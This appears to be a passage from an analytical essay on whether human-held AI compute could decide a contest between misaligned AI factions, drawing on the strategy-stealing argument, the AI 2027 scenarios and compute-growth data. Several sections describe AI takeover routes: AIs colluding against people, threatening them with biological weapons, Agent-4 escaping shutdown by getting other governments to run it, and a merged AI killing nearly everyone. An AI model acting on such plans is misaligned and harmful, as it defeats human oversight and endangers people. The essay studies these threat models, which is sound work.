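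Under the other theorem, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize. It divides itself into *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing coalition, and each group independently chooses its actions in the same way as the opponents. The rules treat everyone alike, so each group expects as much as the opponents do, and the opponents can't expect more than 1/*k*. To use this strategy, the coalition needs to know how its opponents choose their actions.

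In the example where A has 28 units, B has 20 and people have 12, A and people together have two thirds of the chips and could secure two thirds of the prize. B and people have 53% of the chips but could secure only half the prize. A reader of Taylor's proof pointed out that this gap is unavoidable, because in some games a coalition with almost two thirds of the players can't get more than half. A and B together could secure 80%, and people alone could secure nothing.

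In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applied Taylor's argument to AI. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people formed 99 groups and each gained influence as effectively as the AI, they would expect to end up with 99% of the influence. This assumes that for any strategy the AI could use, a human group with similar resources has a comparable strategy that gains it a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence that people can decide later how to use. "Stealing" is a game theory term, and the group doesn't have to watch the AI and copy its moves.

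Christiano notes that a majority can use a minority's strategies, but the reverse isn't always true. For instance, seeking allies who share your goals works better when more of the world shares them.

The essay also lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Several would matter in a contest over chips:

- People may not be able to build capable AIs that do what they want. Christiano considers this the most important failure.
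- People are fragile. An AI could threaten them with an engineered disease that would not harm it.
- A small group that doesn't mind destroying the world can demand an even split. People who want to survive can't credibly make the same threat.
- People spend resources on things other than power. If an AI with 1% of the resources invested all of them in future influence and people invested only a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with nearly 10%.

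Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He was considering a world in which people hold most of the resources and have AIs they can trust. If the two leading AIs are misaligned and people hold 20% of the chips, both conditions fail, and people have no good reason to expect 20% of the influence.

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, doubted that the assumption should be the default even in the more favorable case. Replying to Christiano, Dai argued that an AI that defers to its users will go along with their mistakes, and that users commonly fail to understand subtle strategies. Christiano answered that users wouldn't have to plan each step. They could ask their AI for useful resources and continued control, and it could apply the same knowledge about gaining power as a misaligned AI.

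Dai compared the problem to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player might know that the opponent was taking better positions but be unable to respond except by letting another AI choose every move. This objection is stronger in a fast contest, because people who insisted on approving each step would make their side slower than its rivals, and if they stopped, their chips might no longer be human-held.

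Another commenter compared the assumption to a duel in which one cowboy plans to copy the other. The winning strategy is to shoot first, and copying it after the opponent has fired is useless. A defender replied that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exist, not that anyone wait to copy it. That reply is fair when both sides know the contest has begun, but it doesn't cover people who haven't noticed that two AI factions are competing.

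### The AIs could make a deal

Two factions that can each win by allying with people can also win by allying with each other. Suppose fighting would destroy 30% of the prize, people stayed out, and *m* was 1. With 28 units against B's 20, A would have a 58% chance of winning. A could then expect 41% of the original prize from a war, and B could expect 29%. Both would do better under any peaceful split that gave A between 41% and 71% and B the rest, leaving nothing for people.

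*AI 2027* describes a bargain of this kind. In one version, the leading American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, are both misaligned by 2028. They have different goals but agree to support each other against people. Each persuades its own country's military to rely on it by pointing to the threat from the other country. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a new one, Consensus-1. Officials believe Consensus-1 will serve both nations, but it carries out a compromise between the two AIs and kills nearly everyone in 2030.

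Under the plan, the AIs design the new AI together and replace the old ones in stages, so they don't have to trust each other. If one side broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure already running the new AI, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure.

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI, Safer-4, shares its overseers' goals. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China, and the two AIs divide the resources of space according to their relative power, with most going to Safer-4's side. In exchange for a few percent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. China's leaders get nothing from the deal, but Americans do well because Safer-4 negotiates on their behalf.

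Such a deal is less stable than it looks, at least at first. Suppose any two of the three parties can win a prize of 100, and A and B agree to take 50 each. People, the third party, could offer B 60 to change sides and keep 40. A could then offer people 50, and so on. Whatever the division, two of the parties can do better by leaving out the third. A deal lasts only if something binds the parties to it, as Consensus-1 is meant to do in the story.

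People would have to make their offer before the AIs committed themselves, and AIs could exchange thousands of proposals in the time a government took to arrange a meeting. People's promises might also be hard to believe, because a misaligned faction would have to trust them not to switch it off after it had won. European colonial powers often fought each other and sought local allies, although colonial history is sometimes used as a warning that powerful rivals unite against the weak. Some Native American nations fared better than others partly because of the allies they chose, though few of them ended up better off for it.

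Replacing chips takes time, which gives people another chance to intervene. In *AI 2027*, the two AIs need a supermajority of the chips in both countries to run Consensus-1, and replacing that many takes several months. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a 2026 scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, the AIs estimate that making enough of the new chips will take almost a year. Until then, governments enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips.

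In both scenarios, the AIs need people's help for months after they agree to a deal. Data center owners who refused to install the new hardware could delay or block the deal, even if they had too few chips to win a war. The owners comply in both scenarios because the public treaty promises peace. The scenarios are fiction and give no evidence of how likely such a deal is, but they describe a way to enforce one.

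### A more capable AI may need fewer chips

The pivot condition compares chip counts, so it assumes that every side gets the same useful work from a chip, and a small difference can change the result. With 28, 20 and 12 units, A could beat the other two combined if its model got 15% more work from each chip than theirs did. B would need to get more than twice as much from each chip to win alone.

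A far more capable AI might need hardly any chips. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, one commenter argued that a group with 0.25% of the world's resources could probably win today by hiding and then killing most people in a single attack, because current technology favors attackers. If that is right, the pivot condition and the odds formula are of little use, because both treat compute as the source of strength.

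The best argument that chip counts still matter is that an AI needs chips to stay ahead. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 work at about 50 times human speed, yet they make research only about 50 times faster overall because experiments also need chips. China's developer progresses at half the American pace, mainly because it has less compute. Later, when the two countries' AIs are about equal, the American side has five times as much compute and slowly pulls ahead.

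The 2026 scenario applies the same idea to an AI that has lost its chips. After the US shuts down Agent-4, the AI survives by persuading other governments to run it. It is more capable than the main American model, Elara-3, but expects to lose that advantage because the US has much more compute. Even with the leading Chinese AI as an ally, it puts the chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, so it negotiates instead.

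The deal shows how poorly compute can predict the outcome of a bargain. The Chinese AI receives half of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3's side receive a quarter each. The American side would probably have won a war, but Agent-4 and its ally can threaten people with biological weapons, and Elara-3 cares about the deaths a war would cause. A capable AI with few chips could therefore gain a lot without winning, but to win outright it would probably have to strike before its rivals used their larger fleets to catch up.

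### Human holders could back different sides

"Humans" have so far been one party with one block of chips. In practice the block would belong to companies and governments that might disagree about which faction to help. If some of them join each side, only the difference counts:

(chips lent to B) − (chips lent to A) > A − B

If A has 28 units, B has 20 and humans hold 12, A can force a tie by winning over a sixth of the human-held block. With 2 of those units joining A and 10 joining B, each side has 30, and one more unit moving to A would give it the win. Holders who stay out hurt B less than holders who join A. If all the others join B, B keeps its majority until holders of 4 units stay out. If *m* is 1 and the block splits evenly, B's chance is 43%, almost the same as if everyone had stayed out.

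A faction would therefore have good reason to approach holders separately. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, Agent-4 contacts the leaders of several dozen countries and offers each protection from American dominance. The US responds by setting aside 15% of its AI compute for countries that let American inspectors search their data centers. Its closest allies accept, but more than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse and start running Agent-4.

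Holders could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand to act as a block, with votes in proportion to their compute. Faction A would then have to persuade the holders of more than half of the block's compute, instead of a sixth. The danger is that a faction that won a majority would get all of the chips, including those of holders who voted against it.

Some chips would also be hard to use even if everyone agreed. *AI 2027* supposes in a note that the US has 70% of the world's AI compute but can easily combine only five-sevenths of it. The rest is in small clusters, runs critical services or is too hard to secure. If people could use the same proportion of their 12 units, they would have about 8.6, barely more than A's lead of 8.

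### Running a model that people trust

If people lent their chips to B, the chips would run B's model, and people might never get them back. They could keep control by running a model of their own in support of B. If they distrusted every leading developer's model, the obvious choice would be an open-weight model, which they could run without its developer's cooperation.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The lag has grown slightly since October 2025, according to the organization's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is closer to seven months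 of progress than four.

Other measurements also suggest a lag of more than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills, as of October 2026, and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't train on private tests as easily, so the longer lag may be more realistic. A faction might also be running a model that its developer hadn't released, which would put people further behind.

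No established method converts months of lag into chips. As an illustration, suppose the useful work new models get from each chip doubles or triples every year. The table shows what people's 12 units would then be worth in units of the factions' compute. People need more than 8 of those units to be pivotal.

| Lag of the trusted model | If work per chip doubles each year | If it triples each year |
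|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| 7 months | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| 10 months | 6.7 | 4.8 |

In this example, people would still be pivotal with a four-month lag but not with a ten-month lag. Even this may overstate their influence, because extra copies of a weak model can't always replace a strong one. In the server break-in tests by Air and colleagues, Anthropic's older model rarely succeeded, while one released nine months later usually did. If a task needs an ability that the older model almost entirely lacks, running twice as many copies won't help much.

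An open-weight model may not be trustworthy either, because outsiders can study its weights but can't reliably find hidden goals in them. Several of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which may put off American holders. People inside an AI company could instead run one of its older models or build one that is easier to monitor. In *AI 2027*, the company's staff replace Agent-4 with Safer-1, whose reasoning they can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with the 70-fold speedup Agent-4 could provide.

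People could also use a trusted model to compete as a third side. If their 12 units were as effective as the factions' compute and *m* was 1, they would win 20% of the time against factions with 28 and 20 units. If a lag reduced the block's value to 8 units, their chance would fall to 14%, or to 5% if *m* was also 2. A party this small would usually affect the outcome much more by supporting one faction than by fighting both.

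These discounts greatly increase the compute people would need. To overcome OpenAI's estimated lead over Anthropic at the end of 2025, they would have needed just over 553,000 H100e if every chip was usable and every holder agreed. If only five sevenths of their chips were usable, and holders of a tenth of those joined OpenAI's model, they would have needed about 970,000 H100e with the other holders lending their chips to Anthropic's model, or about 1.5 million with the others running a trusted model two thirds as effective. The strictest estimate of the compute outside both the factions' reach and China was 0.8 to 2.1 million H100e, so people might or might not have had enough in either of these cases.

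## How fast the human-held share shrinks

The estimate of 0.8 to 2.1 million H100e outside China and beyond the factions' reach is for the end of 2025. Chipmakers have since sold more compute than existed in the world then. A university that bought nothing in 2026 still has the same machines, but they are a smaller share of the total, so a faction has less reason to bargain for them.

### Sales and the total stock

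The faster the total stock of compute grows, the faster a fixed holding loses its share. The stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The better-known growth figure is for sales. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The two rates are close because the stock is the sum of all past sales. The stock tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million to 20 million H100e, so that year's sales were about 13.3 million. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, to 33 million, the stock will reach 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. If sales then stayed at 33 million a year, the stock would still grow 1.6-fold in 2027 and 1.4-fold in 2028, so a fixed holding's share would keep shrinking, but more slowly.

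Sales growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia recently started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no revenue from it by the end of July.

### Halving times

If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and a holder buys nothing, then:

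share after *t* years = starting share ÷ *g*^*t*

months for the share to halve = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g*

The table applies this to several growth rates. The last column shows what remains of a 10% share.

| Growth rate | Factor per year | Time to halve | 10% share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stock, average since 2022 | 3.3 | 7 months | 0.9% |
| Total stock, year to mid-2026 | 2.6 | 9 months | 1.5% |
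| Europe 2031's estimate of current growth | 2.2 | 10.5 months | 2.1% |
| Europe 2031's forecast for 2031 | 1.25 | 37 months | 6.4% |
| Capacity to run AI agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6 | 5.5 months | 0.5% |

The 3.3-fold average is an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, and it includes the surge of 2023.

The holders left in the strictest estimate had 6% to 10% of all chips sold by the end of 2025. If they bought nothing in 2026, their share would fall to about 2.5% to 4% by the end of that year.

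Some owners did buy more chips. CoreWeave's active power doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026, which was enough to keep its share of the world's compute roughly constant. But it relied on orders and advance payments from AI developers and hyperscalers, which a university can't get. The owners most likely to keep pace are therefore the ones whose chips are hardest to count as human-held.

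### Why older chips lose ground faster

Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index that, unlike the H100e rating, accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* bases its growth figure on this index.

For every 100 H100e in the stock at the start of the year, chipmakers added 160, and they added 360 units of capacity to run agents for every 100 that existed. If the older chips performed as before, the new ones could run about 2.25 times as many agents per H100e as the older ones (360 ÷ 160).

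This happens because an agent that writes software takes many short turns, such as opening a file, running a test and reading the result. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, notes that these results make the agent's working text very long, while each reply may be only a few hundred tokens. Each turn also repeats the same opening text. To avoid processing it again, the hardware stores intermediate calculations in a cache, but with many agents these caches can fill the chips' memory. The operator must then run fewer agents or take time to redo the calculations.

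Newer systems ease this problem by linking many chips closely together. Nvidia reports that a GB300 system, with 72 linked GPUs, can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200, although rated 8-bit speed per megawatt rose only about 1.8-fold between those generations. It also reports that a Rubin system has up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on agent work (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). Both agent figures are Nvidia's best results on workloads it chose, so typical gains are probably smaller.

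Arithmetic speed matters more for training, so the nine-month halving time is the better guide for people who want to train their own model. The 5.5-month halving time is closer for a contest between running agents. People who started that year with 10% of the world's compute and bought no more would have ended it with 3.8% measured by rated arithmetic speed, but only 2.2% measured by capacity to run agents.

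### How long people stay pivotal

People are pivotal while their block is larger than faction A's lead over faction B. If both factions grow at the same rate, the lead grows at that rate too, and a fixed block eventually falls behind it:

months left = 12 × ln(H ÷ (A − B)) ÷ ln *g*

In the example where faction A has 28 units, faction B has 20 and people have 12, the human-held block is 1.5 times A's lead over B. If both factions grow 2.6-fold a year, A's lead will equal the block in about five months. A will then have 42 units, B will have 30 and people will still have 12, so A will have exactly half the total. Reaching that point would take six months at 2.2-fold growth and 22 months at 1.25-fold. If strength depended on capacity to run agents, it would take only about three months.

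People have more time if the factions are more closely matched. Halving A's lead adds one halving time, or about nine months at 2.6-fold growth. People would remain pivotal for 14 months if A held 26 units against 22, and for 22 months if it held 25 against 23.

When the two factions are exactly equal, people can decide the contest under the majority rule, however small their share becomes. But if strength only sets the odds of winning, their influence fades as their share shrinks. The table starts with 24 units for each faction and 12 for people. The last two columns show how many percentage points people can move either faction's chance of winning by switching sides.

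| Years without buying chips | Each faction's units | People's units | Swing if *m* is 1 | Swing if *m* is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 12 | 20 points | 38 points |
| 1 | 62 | 12 | 9 points | 17 points |
| 2 | 162 | 12 | 4 points | 7 points |
| 3 | 422 | 12 | 1 point | 3 points |

Exact equality between the factions is unrealistic. After three years, a 3% lead would be enough to make people irrelevant under the majority rule. But the factions might not know each other's strength that precisely, and a faction unsure who was ahead would still have a reason to bid for 12 units.

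Real developers also grow at different rates. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending triples each year, while Anthropic's quadruples. If compute grew at the same rates as spending, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI around April 2027, and until then OpenAI's lead would never exceed about 640,000 H100e. A fixed block of 1 million H100e would be pivotal between their models until about August 2027, 20 months after the end of 2025. If both had grown 2.6-fold a year, the block would have been pivotal for only seven months.

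After overtaking OpenAI, Anthropic would quickly widen its lead to more than 3 million H100e at the end of 2027. But spending is a rough guide to compute. Anthropic pays SpaceX unusually high prices, so its compute may be growing more slowly than its spending.

### How much the leading developers could absorb

People could also lose influence because AI developers take over more of the existing supply. In May 2026, Epoch AI illustrated this with two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute between them. They quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, so their share grows by a third each year:

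share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

These developers' share of AI compute reaches about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Everyone else's share falls from 80% to about 20%, even though the others' compute grows roughly 50-fold. If four or five developers grew this fast, they would use up everyone else's share sooner.

Epoch calls the illustration naive, and the result depends heavily on how much faster the developers' compute grows than the world's stock. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year and the two developers tripled their compute every year, they would have about 41% of the stock after five years. If they quadrupled their compute every year, they would need the entire stock in less than four years, so they would have to slow down before then.

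OpenAI's plans suggest growth between those two rates. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and its compute somewhat faster.

Once the leading developers had most of the chip supply, they could quadruple their compute each year only if the chip industry quadrupled the computing power it sold. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to triple annually. It would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029, or about 9% of today's gross world product. Epoch thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

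### How the *AI 2027* forecast has held up

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025 with the scenario *AI 2027*, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. Its unit gives nearly the same totals as Epoch's for recent chips, so the two sets of figures are comparable. The actual figures in the table are Epoch's estimates, except the last, which extends current growth to the end of 2026.

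| | Forecast, April 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | about 6.7 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Google's additions in 2025 | 2.2 million | about 3.6 million |
| xAI's additions in 2025 | 1.3 million | less than 0.55 million |
| Leading developer's compute, end of 2025 | about 1.6 million | 1.74 million |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 52 million |

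Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low, but this was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. Dean overestimated the stock for 2024 and expected it to double in 2025, but it tripled. The 10% figure assumes that the forecast counts all chips sold. If it counts only chips already running, it was too high, because there were 12 to 16 million of those.

By 2026, Dean's forecast was clearly too low. He expected all chipmakers to produce a total of 25 million H100e that year. Epoch expects about 23 million from Nvidia alone, and Broadcom shipped about 3 million more in TPUs in two quarters. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will pass 100 million H100e around September 2027, a few months earlier than he forecast.

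Dean also forecast the share of chips owned by everyone other than Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, xAI, a leading AI company and China's four largest technology companies. That share was an estimated 27% at the end of 2024 and would fall to 14% by the end of 2027, although these owners' holdings would grow sixfold, from about 2.3 million to 14 million H100e.

That decline had hardly begun by the end of 2025. Epoch's figures for Oracle, CoreWeave and the owners it does not list add up to about 25%, though that includes some compute smuggled into China. The two-point difference could easily come from the different methods.

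Among users of compute, Dean projected that each of the two or three leading developers would have 15% to 20% of the world's total by the end of 2027. OpenAI might reach that share a year earlier. Outside forecasters cited by Epoch expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. If OpenAI's new sites are as efficient as Abilene, it would have 5.6 to 6.9 million H100e. About 41 million H100e should be running worldwide by then, so OpenAI's share would be 14% to 17%.

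### Slower growth after 2027

Europe 2031 projects that growth in the world's AI compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The forecast assumes about 700 of these machines by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce enough chips from 2026 on to fill 390 to 430 gigawatts of data centers. Total AI data center capacity would grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370.

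A fixed holding would lose its share much more slowly under this forecast, but not as slowly as the 37-month halving time suggests. Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts, which leaves out the gains in work per watt from each new generation of chips. That probably explains most of the difference between its current growth rate of 2.2-fold a year and Epoch's 2.6-fold. If work per watt kept improving at the rate this difference implies, 1.25-fold growth in power would mean about 1.5-fold growth in H100e, and the share would halve in about 21 months.

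Dean also expected a slowdown after 2027, when a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips, would reduce annual growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, the compute produced would then grow about 1.7-fold each year.

The slowdown would come too late to help people who hold the same chips throughout. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in each of 2026 and 2027, a 10% share at the end of 2025 would fall to 1.5% by the end of 2027.

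### Large sites due in 2027 and 2028

In June 2026, Epoch AI listed the compute it expected at each of the largest data centers due between October 2027 and April 2028.

| Site | Expected compute (H100e) | Date | Owner of the chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | 2.0 million | October 2027 | Google | Google DeepMind |
| Abilene Expansion | 1.5 million | November 2027 | Microsoft | Microsoft |
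| QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | November 2027 | not named | not named |
| Hyperion | 3.7 million | January 2028 | Meta | Meta |
| Stargate UAE | 2.0 million | January 2028 | G42 | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | 1.7 million | March 2028 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Fort Wayne | 1.4 million | April 2028 | Google | Google DeepMind |

The seven sites would have 15.8 million H100e, about four fifths of all the AI compute sold through 2025. Every named user is a leading AI developer or a hyperscaler. Cedar Rapids could be an exception, but a customer that can fill a site that large is probably one of them too. OpenAI's still larger New Mexico site would follow by the end of 2028.

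Epoch's short-range projections have been good so far. In its June list, Epoch projected about 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2 in July, 820,000 at New Carlisle in June and 1 million at Abilene by November. All three sites had about that much in November. Projections a year or more ahead are less reliable, because construction can fall behind and companies can change their plans.

The list also suggests that the size of the largest site will grow more slowly. The record for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. From Colossus 2 in July 2026 to Hyperion in January 2028, it would double about every ten months. Companies may still announce a larger site, but they have little time to build one by then.

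New sites add compute in large steps, so they could change who is pivotal much more suddenly than the growth formulas suggest. Even Fort Wayne, the smallest site in the table, would have more than twice as much compute as OpenAI's estimated lead over Anthropic at the end of 2025. A new site for the leading faction could end people's influence within weeks, and one for the trailing faction might restore it. People who want to bargain would need to know the opening dates as well as the growth rate.

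### Limits on supply, money and permits

Memory is the nearest limit on the supply of AI chips. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which they consider the bottleneck, to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make through 2027. They found that even with this limit, the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. At that rate of production, a fixed holding of chips will soon be a smaller share of the total.

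Money could also run short. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the five hyperscalers' combined capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Linford (2026), in *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers*, reports that Amazon spent more than $77 billion that quarter, over twice its cash flow. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN* (2026) puts Anthropic's committed spending at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute. That equals 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter.

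If investors stopped financing the developers, new orders would fall, and some of the chips that OpenAI or Anthropic had reserved would become available to others. Businesses and governments might be able to rent those chips cheaply, so a financial crisis could even reverse the decline in the human-held share. But Google and Meta could also rent them, and both could pay with income from their large businesses outside AI.

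Local opposition could delay construction in the United States. *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that 13 states have 70% of the data center capacity planned for 2028. Ten of those states were electing governors in November 2026, and nine candidates wanted to pause new data centers. A pause would not affect existing sites, so a faction could keep everything it already had. Developers who couldn't get new buildings would also compete harder for existing ones, including those that smaller customers now use.

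These limits slow growth in the total stock, but they don't stop AI developers from taking a larger share of it by outbidding other users.

### What it would take to keep a constant share

Holders can avoid losing ground by buying new chips. If they buy a fraction *f* of all the compute sold, their share moves toward *f*:

share after *t* years = *f* + (starting share − *f*) ÷ *g*^*t*

If total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, holders who start with 10% of it and buy 5% of new compute will have 6.9% after one year and 5.7% after two. To keep 10%, they must buy 10% of new compute. In the example with 28 units against 20, people who bought more than a seventh of all new chips would stay pivotal indefinitely, provided the two factions kept growing at the same rate.

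That would be expensive. If the stock grows from 20 to 52 million H100e in 2026, a tenth of the increase is 3.2 million, which would cost around $61 billion at Stargate UAE's cost of about $19,000 per H100e. If the stock grows 2.6-fold again in 2027, a tenth of that year's increase would be 8.3 million H100e, which would cost about $125 billion even if the cost per H100e fell to the $15,000 that Dean forecast. The European Union's gigafactory program would pay for only a little over half of the 2026 purchase.

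Holders with limited power and space could replace old machines instead of building new sites. Swapping H100s for GB200s gives about 1.8 times as much compute per megawatt, enough to offset seven months of growth in the world's stock. The gain would be larger for running agents, but the holders would still need money for the new chips and a manufacturer with some to sell.

Keeping control of existing fleets could be cheaper than buying new ones. Amazon's fleet at the end of 2025 would cost about $48 billion to buy at Stargate UAE's price. As long as Amazon's staff can run the fleet without any developer's model, the human-held block grows whenever Amazon buys more chips.
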